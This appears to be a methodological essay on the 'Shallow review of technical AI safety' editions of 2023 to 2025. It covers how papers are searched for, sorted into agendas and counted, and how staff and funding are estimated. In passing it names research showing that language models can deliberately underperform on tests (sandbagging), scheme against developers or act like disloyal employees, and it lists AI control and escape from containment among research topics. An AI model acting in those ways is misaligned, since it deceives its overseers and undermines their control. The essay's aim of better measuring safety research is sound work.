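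The 2025 edition covers 30 November 2024 to 30 November 2025, "with a few exceptions". The previous edition appeared on 29 December 2024 and lists work from that year, so both cover December 2024. *Deliberative Alignment*, an OpenAI paper on teaching models to reason about written safety rules before they answer, appears twice in each edition. A paper on whether models scheme against their developers and another on "feature-aligned" sparse autoencoders (networks trained to do sparse coding) also appear in both editions.

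Adding the editions together to get a total for 2023 to 2025 counts these papers more than once. The repeats distort comparisons between years less, because they raise both years' totals.

The overlap could show directly how much the search improved, because both editions drew on the same set of papers published in December 2024. If the 2024 edition had 20 papers from that month and the 2025 edition had 50 (invented figures), the second search would have listed 2.5 times as many. Growth in the field would then explain only a factor of about 1.07 in the overall 2.67-fold increase.

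This test would exaggerate how much the search improved for papers from the rest of the year. The first team had at most a few weeks to notice December's papers, while the second had nearly a year, in which the good ones gathered votes, citations and links.

A better test would run the 2025 code on the whole of the 2024 period. The keyword part should work well, since old abstracts are still on arXiv. The author part could exaggerate growth, because the compilers presumably chose the 120 researchers for their importance in 2025, and some of them may have published little the year before. Someone would also have to judge the old papers by the standards the team applied to the new ones.

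### Right links, wrong names

The three invented titles and one invented critique that AE Studio's commenter found in 2025 were added after the search. The commenter supplied the real titles. By mid-February 2026, all three were on the agenda's page on the review's website, *The "Neglected Approaches" Approach*, and they are now in the post too. The post no longer includes the invented critique, "The 'Alignment Bonus' is a Dangerous Mirage", and its space for critiques is blank.

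Other errors remained in the post in July 2026. Six of the eight outputs under "Synthetic data for alignment" have the wrong authors. They include the inoculation-prompting paper credited to Said Boulite and *LongSafety*, which is by Mianqiu Huang and colleagues but is attributed to Mansour Sharabiani and two others. Arb Research's apparently earlier version has the right lead author for all six, and the right people are still among the names at the top of the current entry. The mistakes therefore seem to have been introduced late, perhaps during the final formatting, which the team gave to language models.

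Mistakes like these don't change the number of links, because a real paper with an invented title still counts once. The invented critique is worse, because no real paper matched it and a tally of critiques would have included it. Wrong names also matter to anyone who uses the map to study people. A reader who compared the names listed for 2024 and 2025 would find half a dozen apparent newcomers to synthetic data who had written none of the papers.

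### Estimating what nobody found

Readers tend to judge a list's completeness by whether it includes the work they know. One reader of the 2024 edition wrote that, judging by intuition, almost nothing seemed to be missing. Another pointed out that the list lacked the Whole Brain Architecture Initiative. A year later the list was 2.7 times as long.

Capture–recapture, which biologists use to count animals, is less subjective. They catch some fish in a lake, mark them and put them back, then later catch a second batch. If a third of the second batch have marks, the first catch was probably about a third of all the fish in the lake.

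The same reasoning works for papers. Suppose one search finds n₁ relevant papers, a second finds n₂, and m papers are in both. The second search found a fraction m ÷ n₁ of the papers that the first had found. If it is equally good at finding papers that the first search missed, it found that same fraction of all N relevant papers. So n₂ ÷ N is about m ÷ n₁, which gives

N ≈ n₁ × n₂ ÷ m.

In an invented example, a keyword search finds 400 relevant papers and a search by author finds 300, with 200 in common. The estimated total is 400 × 300 ÷ 200, or 600 papers. Together the two searches find 400 + 300 − 200, or 500, so they miss about 100 and cover about 83 per cent of the total.

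The weak point is the assumption that the second search is as likely to find papers the first one missed as papers it found. Well-known researchers are more likely to be on the list of 120, and probably also more likely to write "AI safety" in an abstract. Collections of links favour papers that people have already noticed. When two searches favour the same papers, the overlap m is too large and the estimate of N is too low.

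Another invented example shows how large the error can be. Of 1,000 relevant papers, 400 are by people well known in the field and 600 are by outsiders. Each search finds 80 per cent of the first group and 10 per cent of the second.

| | Papers that exist | Found by search 1 | Found by search 2 | Found by both | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Well-known authors | 400 | 320 | 320 | 256 | 400 |
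| Outsiders | 600 | 60 | 60 | 6 | 600 |
| All, in one calculation | 1,000 | 380 | 380 | 262 | 551 |

Together the searches found 498 papers, which is 90 per cent of the estimated 551 but only half of the field. The estimate is too low because both searches missed the same people, so the compilers would wrongly conclude that their list was nearly complete.

The formula can also overestimate the total. A scrape of forum posts and a search of arXiv overlap little because many posts never become papers. If the first found 300 items and the second 400, with only 10 in common, the formula would give 12,000. The two searches must be able to find the same items. For the 2025 edition, the keyword search and the search by author would be a reasonable pair if both were limited to arXiv, and the 3,300 published candidate links are a good starting point. Somebody would need to apply one standard of relevance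 to both sets of results and match papers by link, since a wrong title would cause a match to be missed and raise the estimate.

As the table shows, estimating each group separately and adding the results gives the right total of 1,000. This is harder in practice because the estimate for outsiders depends on only six shared papers. If there had by chance been four, the estimate for that group would have been 900, and with nine it would have been 400. The method is least precise for the people whom the compilers are most likely to miss. Searching harder among them, for instance through university departments or conferences that nobody on the team usually follows, would make it more precise.

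## How work is sorted into agendas

After finding a paper, the compilers have to decide which agenda it belongs to. Arb Research group papers by their methods, their aims or "something sociological about leaders and collaborators", and these criteria can conflict. For example, a paper that uses interpretability tools to detect when a model is lying, written by a team best known for monitoring, could go under any of three headings.

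Some agendas are also mainly groupings made by the compilers. Arb Research call Anthropic's circuits work, which traces computations inside a language model, very coherent. They put "iterative alignment", which adjusts models by optimising their output, at the other extreme and call it "enormous, leaderless and unselfconscious". In 2023 Gavin Leech wrote that this work was "not really an agenda", and a year later the compilers marked it "Non-agenda". By 2025 they had made it a group with six headings.

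The study of odd model behaviour, such as strings of text that make a model malfunction, also came to be listed as an agenda. Leech described it as "not an agenda but a multiplier on others", and *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2024* called it "not an agenda, an input". The 2025 edition covers much the same subject under "Model psychopathology", in a new group on model psychology, with a theory of how the work will help and an estimate of how many people do it. The researchers may have become more organised, but the reviews' compilers had certainly become more willing to use the word "agenda", which by itself raises the number of agendas.

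### Three schemes in three years

The 2023 edition has four topic groups and a fifth section for organisations with mixed projects. The 2024 edition has six groups, and the 2025 edition has seven plus a section on large companies.

| Kind of work | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Testing what models can do | Understand existing models | Understand existing models | Evals |
| Interpretability | Understand existing models | Understand existing models | White-box safety |
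| Training models to behave well | Control the thing | Control the thing | mostly Black-box safety |
| Formal guarantees about what a system does | Theory | Control the thing | Safety by construction |
| Using AI to supervise AI | Make AI solve it | Make AI solve it | Make AI solve it; Black-box safety |
| Game theory for AI systems | Theory | Theory | Multi-agent first |
| An organisation's mixed projects | Labs with miscellaneous efforts | Miscellaneous | Labs, or scattered by subject |

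Research on formal guarantees has been in a different group every year. The theory group lost this work in 2024 and game theory in 2025, so theory would appear to be shrinking under the top-level headings even if nobody had changed what they were doing.

In 2023, Leech intended to give each piece of work one place, and found organisations that make many different bets "awkward for a topic taxonomy". The compilers in 2024 noticed that much of the "juiciest work" had ended up under Miscellaneous. They concluded that either their taxonomy was wrong or a tree was the wrong structure. A tree puts each item under a single branch, but one project in this field can serve several purposes.

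Arb Research kept the tree in 2025 but let people and papers appear on several branches. Four of the six papers under "Debate", in the group Make AI solve it, also appear under a Black-box safety heading for using existing models to align other models. Arb Research also dropped the Miscellaneous group and spread the leftover work across headings called "Other interpretability", "Other evals", "Other corrigibility" and "Various Redteams".

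The main division used to be between control and understanding, and is now between black-box and white-box safety. Black-box methods work with a model's inputs and outputs, while white-box methods examine its internal workings. Much of the research doesn't fit this division neatly. Unlearning, which removes knowledge or abilities from a trained model, is in the black-box group, but the compilers label eight of its papers "mostly white-box" and five "mostly black-box". Lie detectors are in the white-box group, although the compilers define them as "white- or black-box". Arb Research admit that the white-box section "isn't very conceptually clean". The relative size of the two groups is therefore a poor measure of how much research examines the internal workings of models.

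They also tried to make the agendas "less charisma-based and more about solution type". A 2024 entry named after Timaeus, a research group, became "Learning dynamics and developmental interpretability". The theory team of the Alignment Research Center (ARC) had an entry under its own name, and its subject is now called "Heuristic explanations". The change is incomplete. One 2025 heading is AE Studio's name for its own programme, and the entry under another, "Brainlike-AGI Safety", lists only Steve Byrnes.

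Headings based on solutions are better for following ideas because they can include people outside the original team. For example, "Heuristic explanations" now includes a paper by John Dunbar and Scott Aaronson, neither of whom is named in the 2024 entry. But this means a list can grow after its heading changes even if the original team produces no more than before.

### Following two entries through the series

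EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, had an entry for its interpretability work in both 2023 and 2024. The two entries describe the work in the same words, as making "tools to investigate questions like path dependence of training" (whether the order of events in training affects the finished model), but Nora Belrose is the only person named in both.

The 2025 edition has no such entry. EleutherAI appears mainly as a funder, for instance of research on making openly released models harder to misuse. A reader comparing the headings would conclude that its interpretability programme had closed or was no longer visible.

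Belrose is a named author of eight works in the 2025 edition. Five are under "Sparse Coding", one is under "Reverse engineering", and one, on how models refuse requests, is under "Monitoring concepts". The eighth, on detecting unusual internal processing, is in the black-box group. The paper on refusals was also one of three outputs listed in EleutherAI's 2024 entry, so at least that paper moved to a different heading without changing.

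The rise from three papers to eight does not show that the programme grew, either, because the compilers searched much harder in 2025 and Belrose may have written some of the eight with people outside EleutherAI. Readers can't judge the programme's size from the headings, and the papers show only that the work continued.

The classification of activation engineering has changed in each edition. In this work, researchers change the numbers a model computes internally while it runs, to see what those numbers do or to steer the model's behaviour. In 2023 Leech listed the same outputs under two entries, one in interpretability and one in model editing, so his one-to-one rule had already failed in the first edition. The 2024 edition had one entry, under "Control the thing". The 2025 edition has two again, "Activation engineering" in the white-box group and "Inference-time: Steering" in the black-box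 group.

The number of entries falls from two to one in 2024, then returns to two in 2025. Someone following interpretability by its headings would see activation engineering disappear and return a year later. The 2025 boundary is also hard to apply. Arb Research defines the steering heading as changing a model's internal representations or output probabilities "without touching weights" (the values a model learns in training), but the first paper listed there is *Steering Language Models with Weight Arithmetic*.

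### Splitting and merging

Three papers in both editions clearly show the effect of splitting. RE-Bench compares AI agents with human experts on research tasks. Another paper reports that models can deliberately do badly on tests, and a third reports that they can scheme when their instructions give them a reason to. The 2024 edition puts all three in one entry, on capability and safety evaluations. The 2025 edition puts them under three agendas: autonomy evals, sandbagging evals and AI scheming evals.

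The papers are identical, so the increase from one agenda to three comes entirely from how the map divides them. Overall, evaluations and red-teaming went from two agendas in 2024 to twelve in 2025. Arb Research say they gave evaluations their own top-level group because the subject had become "so massive". It may well have grown a lot, but the number of agendas isn't separate evidence of that growth. If next year's compilers go back to two broad agendas, the count will fall by ten even if researchers carry on with the same work.

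Arb Research made many local splits and mergers as they worked through the agendas. Most likely, somebody created "Pragmatic interpretability" from part of "Other interpretability" and copied the details across. Both entries have the same ten names in the same order and the same staff estimate, and the theory of change for "Other interpretability" ends with "Or be 'pragmatic'." Copying would explain why the philosopher David Chalmers is named under "Pragmatic interpretability" though his paper is under "Other interpretability".

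Sometimes merged entries reflect a real change in the research. In 2023 Leech had one entry for David "davidad" Dalrymple's Open Agency Architecture, in which an AI plans using a world model that people can understand, and another for systems that must prove their actions safe. He wrote that he hoped the two would merge. The 2024 edition covers both in a single entry, under what is now called guaranteed safe AI, and describes it as a multi-team agenda "with some big differences". It lists *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* among the outputs and names people from both earlier entries.

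A shared label and a shared statement of aims are better evidence that agendas have merged than two headings becoming one. Even so, the compilers divided the subject again in 2025, giving a separate heading to the non-agentic "Scientist AI" proposed by Yoshua Bengio, who was among the people named in the 2024 entry. The number of headings again went from two to one to two, but this time the merger probably reflects what researchers did. To distinguish such mergers from editorial tidying, a reader has to look for joint papers, shared funding or people who describe themselves as part of the merged agenda.

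### The same projects in other schemes

Others have divided the field differently. Thomas Larsen and Eli Lifland sorted it mostly by who was doing the work. The CHAI postdoc's 2025 scheme is more like a textbook's table of contents. The first three of Casper and Mindermann's four areas follow an AI system from risk assessment through development to control after release. The table shows where three projects from the 2022 overview would fit in each scheme, based on headings and examples. Someone else could reasonably place one or two of them differently.

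| Scheme | Overseeing a model's written reasoning | Testing whether a model could seek power | Tracing circuits inside a model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 overview | its own row | part of ARC's row | part of Anthropic's row |
| CHAI postdoc, 2025 | runtime monitoring | red-teaming or benchmarking | mechanistic interpretability |
| Shallow review, 2025 | chain of thought monitoring | autonomy evals | reverse engineering |
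| Singapore report, 2026 | control, monitoring and intervention | loss-of-control risk assessment | probably verification |

The 2022 overview has no row for interpretability. It covers the topic in its rows for Anthropic, Conjecture and Redwood, which also did other work. Someone who compared its row titles with the 2025 Shallow review would see interpretability go from having no row to being a top-level group, though people at all three organisations were already working on it in 2022.

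Larsen and Lifland also gave each row a "problem focus", which for ARC was "inaccessible information". This describes ARC's attempt to find out what a model knows but doesn't report. It doesn't fit the power-seeking tests that Beth Barnes was developing there, which shows how a label for an organisation can easily miss half of its work.

The postdoc's scheme puts monitoring, red-teaming and benchmarking in one top-level group, while the Singapore report puts monitoring under control and testing under risk assessment. A funder who used both schemes to measure what share of the same papers is about "evaluation" could get very different answers. The Singapore report also classes checking a model's reasoning as development if it happens during training and as control if it happens after release.

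Casper and Mindermann provide a second index, arranged by policy area. It lists their section on openly released models under cyber misuse, biological and chemical security, child safety and open-weight safety. This is useful to a policymaker who works on one of these areas, but anyone who adds up the entries across areas will count the section at least four times.

Sorting the same papers under a second scheme can help check a trend found under the first. If chain-of-thought monitoring grew under the Shallow review's headings, someone could sort the same two years' papers by the postdoc's scheme and see whether runtime monitoring grew too. If both grew, the rise would not depend on where one team drew its boundaries, though it could still come from a better search for papers in the later year.

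### Do the extra labels hold steady?

The 2024 and 2025 editions also label many agendas using two schemes from outside the map. One is a list of 13 core problems that Dalrymple published in August 2023. The other, from the researcher Richard Ngo, classifies work by its broad approach and by how hard its supporters assume alignment will be. If the labels kept their meaning from one edition to the next, they could link editions whose headings don't match.

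Arb Research define the approaches fairly clearly. Engineering adjusts a system by repeated trials on its outputs, behavioural work studies how outputs depend on inputs, cognitive work tries to understand the algorithms inside, and mathematical or philosophical work supplies concepts for the others. On difficulty, the optimistic case includes models whose written reasoning is faithful and whose dangerous abilities are harder to develop than alignment. The worst case includes widespread power-seeking and hidden messages, and the "pessimistic" case is in between.

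Both editions give an approach and a difficulty for 14 agendas that are fairly easy to match. The approach is the same for 12 of them, if "cognitivist science" in 2025 means the same as "cognitive" in 2024 and the behavioural labels also correspond. The difficulty is the same for only seven. The table below shows some of the 14, and the numbers in its last column stand for these difficulties: human values are hard to specify (1), goals generalise badly to new situations (4), systems with different goals tend to seek the same means (5), a superintelligence could fool its human supervisors (7), humans can't bargain with a superintelligence as equals (9), and a system could escape containment (12).

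| Agenda | Approach, 2024 → 2025 | Difficulty, 2024 → 2025 | Problems, 2024 → 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse coding | cognitive → engineering, cognitive | pessimistic → average | 1, 7 → 1, 4, 7 |
| Causal abstractions | cognitive, unchanged | pessimistic → worst-case | 1, 7 → 4 |
| Activation engineering | engineering, cognitive, unchanged | pessimistic → average | 1, 4, 5, 7, 9 → 1 |
| Developmental interpretability | cognitive, unchanged | pessimistic → worst-case | 4, unchanged |
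| Red-teaming | behavioural, unchanged | pessimistic → average | 4, 12, unchanged |
| Debate | engineering, cognitive, unchanged | worst-case, unchanged | 1, 7, unchanged |
| Guaranteed safe AI | cognitive → engineering, cognitive | nearly worst-case → worst-case | 1, 4, 7, 9, 12, unchanged |

Four of the seven changes in difficulty are to "average", which isn't among the cases that Arb Research define. It may be another word for the middle case, which would remove most of those four changes. The other three, all in interpretability, went from pessimistic to worst-case. These seem more likely to come from a different person filling in the form, or the same person filling it in on a different day, than from a change in researchers' views. It is hard to believe that researchers in three separate lines of interpretability all became more pessimistic in the same year while those working on sparse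 coding didn't.

The labels showing which problems each agenda addresses are no more consistent. Activation engineering was first listed as addressing five problems and later only one, though the description of its aim barely changed. Causal abstractions, which aims to match a network's workings to a simpler model of causes and effects, was first listed as addressing two problems and later a single different one.

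These labels are Arb Research's "best guess" about which problems an agenda would affect if it succeeded. This is hard to judge, because one compiler may imagine a modest success and another a complete one. The approach labels are probably more consistent, because a reader can check them against what a paper does. But the compilers drafted each edition from the last, and may have copied labels without revisiting them. Matching labels would be much better evidence of consistency if whoever assigned the second set hadn't seen the first.

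Adding up the labels also brings back the problem of which unit to count. *Orthodox Problems* (2025), a page on the Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety's website, gives the number of agendas for each of Dalrymple's problems, which it describes as "noncanonical". It lists 29 agendas for goals that generalise badly, 26 for a superintelligence fooling its supervisors, and none for the fear that any plan to prevent catastrophe would be too complex to understand. The 13 numbers add up to 128 labels rather than 128 agendas, because many agendas have several labels.

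Four of the 26 agendas in the second group are tests for deception, scheming, sandbagging and situational awareness (for example, whether a model knows that it is being tested). In 2024 a single entry covered these subjects and was labelled "none; a barometer for risk". The compilers added four agendas to the total by splitting that entry and changing their minds about whether tests help to solve a problem. The labels would be more useful if the compilers attached them to individual papers under written rules, because splitting a heading would then not change the count.

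### Leaving the sorting to software

Arb Research tried using a language model to revise the taxonomy from the bottom up to fit the papers. They report that the results "weren't very good", but don't say how they judged them. They are considering more specialised methods, such as representing each paper's content as a list of numbers and grouping papers with similar lists.

Such clustering software may do better, but it tends to group papers that use similar language, and people working on one agenda can share an aim but use quite different methods. Better clusters also wouldn't be enough to make editions comparable. If the compilers reran the software each year, it would produce new clusters that somebody would have to match with the old ones. To follow a trend, the compilers would need to form the clusters once, from several years' papers together, and then count each year's papers in each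 cluster.

A model may be more useful for applying categories that people have already defined. If the published data still include the agendas a model first suggested for the 2025 links, anyone could compare them with the team's final choices to see which headings differ most often. A heading that a careful person and a language model often apply differently probably needs a better definition.

### Building a crosswalk

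Official statisticians face the same difficulty when they revise a list of industries or diseases. In 1999 the United States began using a new edition of the International Classification of Diseases for its death statistics. To measure the effect, the National Center for Health Statistics coded deaths from 1996 under both editions and, for each cause, divided the number under the new rules by the number under the old. The ratio for influenza and pneumonia was about 0.7. Without it, a reader could have mistaken the change in rules for a fall of about 30 per cent in deaths from those diseases.

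Map compilers could do much the same. They would first define every heading in both editions briefly, with one example of work that belongs under it and one that falls just outside. Then they would match the headings in a table called a crosswalk. Part of a crosswalk for 2024 and 2025 might look like this.

| 2024 | 2025 | Relation |
|---|---|---|
| Sparse coding | Sparse Coding | one to one |
| Capability and safety evaluations | Capability, autonomy, sandbagging and scheming evals, among others | split |
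| White-box dishonesty detection; indirect deception monitoring | Lie and deception detectors | mostly merged |
| EleutherAI interpretability | parts of Sparse Coding, Reverse engineering and Monitoring concepts | scattered |
| none | Inoculation prompting | new heading |

The table's claims still need to be tested on papers. The compilers would draw a random sample of papers from both years and remove the headings. Two people, at least one of them from outside the team, would then independently sort every paper under both schemes. Since a paper can have several headings in 2025, the simplest method is to decide, yes or no, whether each heading applies.

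The share of papers on which the two people agree can be misleading. Suppose that each of them puts 6 papers out of 100 under some heading, but only 2 are the same. They agree on those 2 and on the 90 that neither chose, so their agreement is 92 per cent. Two people who each picked 6 papers at random would agree about 89 per cent of the time, because most papers obviously go elsewhere. Cohen's kappa, a standard measure, corrects for this:

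kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement).

Agreement corrected for chance is (0.920 − 0.887) ÷ (1 − 0.887) here, or about 0.29, where 1 would be perfect agreement and 0 no better than chance. With around 70 agendas, most headings are rare, so a map's reported agreement could exceed 90 per cent even if its sorters were close to guessing on many of them.

For headings with good agreement, the sample can also be used to correct the counts for a change of heading. For example, if the sorters put 40 of the sampled papers under an old heading and 50 under its successor, the new heading is 1.25 times as broad. If the published lists grew from 60 papers to 150, a factor of 2.5, dividing by 1.25 leaves a factor of 2. The compilers would still have to divide by the growth in coverage. If the search had become twice as thorough, that would account for the rest of the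 increase.

A random sample of 200 papers would contain only about three for an average agenda, far too few to test agendas individually. The compilers would have to sample more heavily from the agendas they cared about, or test broader groups such as all evaluations together. The work is manageable, since at three minutes per paper under each scheme, each person would need 20 hours for 200 papers, compared with the roughly 140 hours the team spent on the 2025 entries.

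The compilers should choose the minimum acceptable kappa before they see the results, or they will be tempted to keep whichever categories show an interesting trend. Categories that fail can be merged into a broader one, which the sorters then test. Sparse coding would probably pass on its own, since its description hardly changed between 2024 and 2025. The separate headings for deception, scheming and sandbagging seem much less likely to pass, but a single category for all three might. The compilers would have to decide where unlearning belongs before they could report a trend in black-box versus white-box work.

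## What the numbers attached to an agenda measure

Even if the headings stayed the same every year, anyone comparing the size of two parts of the field would have to decide what to count. The Shallow reviews offer four measures: the number of agendas, the outputs listed under them, the people working on them and the funding they receive. Staff are given as full-time equivalents (FTEs), so two people who each work half-time on an agenda count as one.

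| Measure | How the compilers get it | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agendas | divide up the work and count the headings | yes | yes | yes |
| Outputs | collect links and place them under headings | lists without totals | lists without totals | lists with totals |
| FTEs | estimate, sometimes with corrections from the people listed | mostly single figures, many blanks | mostly ranges | mostly ranges |
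| Funding | look for public figures | "Resources" | money announced in 2023–24 | funders' names and a few stray sums |

Gavin Leech suggested in *Shallow review of live agendas in alignment & safety* that the funding and staff figures "might be a reasonable proxy" for the size of an entry. The two sets of figures disagree with each other, which makes them less convincing as a proxy.

### Theory and model psychology in 2025

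The 2025 edition has a group called Theory, for mathematical and philosophical work on agents, goals and concepts. Another group, Model psychology, covers the values, character and odd behaviour of language models.

| | Theory | Model psychology |
|---|---|---|
| Agendas | 9 | 5 |
| Listed outputs | 65 | 64 |
| Outputs per agenda | 7.2 | 12.8 |
| Estimated FTEs | 14–73, for 8 of the 9 agendas | 45–100, for 3 of the 5 agendas |
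| Funding | no sums given | two partial sums |

Theory has nearly twice as many agendas as model psychology but about the same number of outputs, 65 to 64. The difference of one is not meaningful, because the heading for character training gives a count of 13 but the list below it has 14, which would bring model psychology to 65 as well. Three works also appear under two model psychology agendas each, so the 64 listings represent 61 separate works.

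Going by the staff estimates, model psychology probably has more people than theory. The two ranges overlap, so theory could still have more, but only if most of its agendas were near the top of their ranges. Six of theory's agendas have an estimate of 1–10, and two of those six list only one person. For ranges this wide, the geometric mean (the square root of the product of the low and high figures) is probably a better guess than the midpoint. It gives about 3 people for a range of 1–10, instead of 5.5. On that basis, theory has about 29 people and model psychology about 62.

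The total for theory leaves out agent foundations, for which Arb Research name eight people but give no estimate. The total for model psychology leaves out character training and the writing of model specifications (documents that set out how a model should behave), though teams at Anthropic and OpenAI work on both. Including these areas would probably widen model psychology's lead.

The comparison also depends on whether theory's subgroups are counted. Four of its nine agendas are in two subgroups, corrigibility (keeping an AI willing to accept correction) and ontology identification (working out what concepts an AI uses). Both subgroups belong to theory in all three editions, so leaving them out would be a mistake. The five agendas directly under the main heading have 30 outputs, so counting only those would give theory as many agendas as model psychology and fewer than half as many outputs.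 It would also leave out the learning-theoretic agenda, one of the most mathematical on the map, which was directly under Theory in 2024 and is now in a subgroup.

Theory's share of the whole field varies even more. It accounts for about one in eight of the 2025 agendas and about 8 per cent of the listed outputs. Separate staff estimates exist for 63 agendas and add up to about 1,140 people at the low ends of the ranges and 2,870 at the high ends. Theory accounts for 1.2 per cent of the low total and 2.5 per cent of the high one. These totals are rough, because some people work on several agendas and three of the estimates are "100+", with no upper limit. Even so, a reader could cite the same edition to put theory at about an eighth of the field or about a fiftieth.

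### How many agendas are there, effectively?

A simple count treats tests of whether models can copy themselves, with 3 outputs, as equal to red-teaming, with 57. One way to allow for size is to calculate an effective number of agendas:

effective number = 1 ÷ Σp²

Here p is an agenda's share of the group's outputs, and Σ means adding the squares of all the shares. If someone picks two outputs at random, putting the first back before picking the second, p² is the chance that both come from that agenda. The sum is the chance that both come from the same agenda, whichever it is. With n agendas of equal size, that chance is 1/n, so the formula gives n. When a few agendas dominate, two picks match more often and the effective number falls. Ecologists use the same formula to measure species diversity.

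Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety's *Evals* (2025) gives the output counts for the twelve evaluation agendas: 5, 34, 13, 6, 11, 5, 13, 7, 9, 3, 57 and 20, or 183 in total. Red-teaming accounts for 57 of them, or 31 per cent. The squares of all twelve shares add up to 0.164, and 1 ÷ 0.164 is about 6.1, so the outputs are about as concentrated as if they were split equally among six agendas.

| Group | Agendas | Outputs | Share of the largest agenda | Effective number |
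|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluations | 12 | 183 | 31% | 6.1 |
| Theory | 9 | 65 | 15% | 8.1 |
| Model psychology | 5 | 64 | 27% | 4.8 |

So evaluations have more agendas than theory but a lower effective number, because half of their outputs are in two large agendas.

The effective number changes less than a simple count when the headings change slightly. If next year's compilers split the five outputs on measuring progress towards AGI into groups of two and three, the number of agendas would rise from 12 to 13, but the effective number would stay at 6.1. Merging the agendas on deception, scheming and sandbagging, which are hard to tell apart, would lower the count from 12 to 10 and the effective number only from 6.1 to 5.6.

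If the compilers instead split a large agenda, such as dividing red-teaming into three agendas of 19 outputs each, the effective number would rise to 10.1 without any new research. The effective number doesn't show whether those 57 outputs are variations on one idea or several ideas that nobody has separated. Any fault in the output counts also affects it.

### What counts as an output

Some of the faults are duplicates. *Agentic Misalignment*, a paper on language models acting like disloyal employees, and Petri, an auditing tool from Anthropic, each appear twice in the red-teaming list. Both also appear under Anthropic, and each has a fourth listing, *Agentic Misalignment* under scheming evaluations and Petri under capability evaluations. Two other works appear twice in the capability list. Removing the repeats within each list leaves 55 outputs for red-teaming and 32 for capabilities, and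 raises the effective number for evaluations from 6.1 to 6.2.

Those duplicates hardly matter for comparing large groups, and software could remove most of them. The amount of work behind each output is harder to allow for. In the capability list, a randomised trial of whether AI tools speed up experienced programmers counts as one output, and so does a forum post arguing that one curve fits some published data worse than another. The learning-theoretic agenda has six outputs, one of which is a whole category of posts on LessWrong. Under "Debate", a series of posts by the UK government's AI Security Institute also counts as one, but in model psychology an essay called *the void* and its follow-up count as two.

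Authors can raise an agenda's publication count by splitting their work into smaller pieces. A theorist who posts ten short notes in a year appears more productive than one who combines the same material into a single paper.

The number of outputs per person also varies widely between agendas. Arb Research estimate that more than 100 people work on safeguards, such as classifiers that block harmful requests, but they list only six outputs. "Other corrigibility" has nine outputs from an estimated 1–10 people. Post-training, the adjustment of a model after its initial training, has a low ratio like that of safeguards. Its section lists 43 outputs across six headings for an estimated staff of more than 500, or fewer than one output for every eleven people. The eight theory agendas with staff estimates have 55 outputs from 14–73 people, or roughly 0.8 to 4 per person.

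Output counts favour lines of work in which publishing is the job. A company's safeguards team may spend most of its time running a system that thousands of customers use, and may have good reason not to publish how it works. A researcher without a product has little to show except papers and posts. Comparing theory with post-training by outputs therefore mostly measures this difference in publishing, not how hard people work. Output counts are more reliable for comparing agendas with similar publishing habits, such as two kinds of academic interpretability.

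### Staff estimates

The 2025 methods section describes the search for papers in some detail but not how the team estimated staff. Of the 63 estimates, 54 are ranges. In 29 of these the high figure is at least five times the low one, and in 16 it is ten times. An agenda could grow from one person to ten and keep the label 1–10.

Comparing two ranges increases the uncertainty. The smallest possible growth factor is the low end of the new range divided by the high end of the old one, and the largest is the high end of the new range divided by the low end of the old one.

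| Agenda | 2024 | 2025 | Change the figures allow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse coding | 10–50 | 50–100 | anything from no change to 10 times as many |
| Causal abstractions | 1–10 | 10–30 | anything from no change to 30 times as many |
| Weak-to-strong generalisation | 10–50 | 2–20 | anything from a fall of 96% to a doubling |
| Control | 9 | 5–50 | anything from a fall of 44% to 5.6 times as many |
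| AE Studio's programme | 1–10 | 15 | growth of at least half |
| Red-teaming | 10–50 | 100+ | at least a doubling |

Weak-to-strong generalisation, which uses weaker models to supervise stronger ones, probably shrank relative to the rest of the map between 2024 and 2025. *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2024* names eight people and lists five outputs for the agenda. Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety's *Weak-to-strong generalization* (2025) names three people and lists four outputs, in an edition with far more links overall. The evidence for the relative decline is the short 2025 list of outputs, although that edition puts at least one paper with "weak to strong generalization" in its title under a different heading. The staff figures add little, because their ranges overlap between 10 and 20 and the number of staff may not have changed.

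The figures for control have a different problem. The nine people counted in 2024 were apparently all connected with Redwood Research, a non-profit that developed the idea. The 2025 entry names Redwood, three large AI companies and the UK institute, so its low estimate of five people can't be right unless Redwood shrank a good deal. The compilers might have noticed this if they had added up the numbers for each organisation.

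Only the last two rows clearly show growth. AE Studio's figure is more believable because it covers a single company, and someone from that company corrected other details in the entry without disputing the figure. The increase for red-teaming could come from more people or from a broader heading. Its listed outputs rose from 21 to 57, almost exactly in line with the whole list, so they give no sign that red-teaming grew faster than other subjects.

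It is also unclear who was counted, and over what period. Alex Altair told the 2024 compilers that his agenda had two people "averaged throughout 2024", but other entries may give the number on the day somebody checked. Leech put EleutherAI's interpretability team at about 12 people plus about 50 part-time volunteers in 2023, and the next edition gives 6. Excluding the volunteers, the figure fell by half. If each volunteer gave a fifth of a working week, the 2023 figure would be 22 and the fall would be 73 per cent. The 2024 edition quotes a figure of 80 for OpenAI's Safety Systems team, with the caveat that this includes many people who work on preventing bad language and copyright violations.

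Many of these problems would take little work to fix. The compilers could give low, central and high estimates, state the date, and list the organisations they included. Next year's team could then update each part separately.

### Did half of the post-training staff disappear?

Leech estimated in 2023 that about 1,000 people worked on post-training. The 2024 edition gives "1000+", and the 2025 edition gives ">500 in some sense". On a graph, the number could appear to halve between 2024 and 2025.

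The figures don't show this. "More than 500" is a minimum, so it would be true of 600 people or of 6,000. If 1,200 people had worked on post-training in each of these years, the last two statements would be correct and the first would be a reasonable approximation. The compilers may have become more cautious or found a stricter definition, and "in some sense" suggests that they weren't sure whom to include. The same team may train a model to be more useful to customers and to refuse dangerous requests. If 2,000 people spent a quarter of their time on training models to refuse such requests, either 2,000 or 500 would be a defensible count.

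Misreading the figures would also distort the other agendas' shares of staff. At the low ends of the 2025 ranges, all other agendas together have about 1,140 people. If a reader added 1,000 for post-training one year and 500 the next, the total would fall from 2,140 to 1,640, and every other agenda's share would rise by 30 per cent even though nobody had moved. Because this one uncertain figure can be larger than all the small agendas combined, anyone comparing shares should calculate them with and without post-training.

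### Money listed under one agenda

The funding figures often cover a whole organisation rather than the agenda they are listed beside. Some entries give funding to the dollar, which makes these figures look more exact than the staff figures.

- In 2023, Leech listed Redwood's entire $5.3 million under two agendas. Both entries say "whole org", but anyone adding up the column would get $10.6 million.
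- The same edition lists $10.6 million for the whole Center for AI Safety under an agenda on detecting deception by indirect signs.
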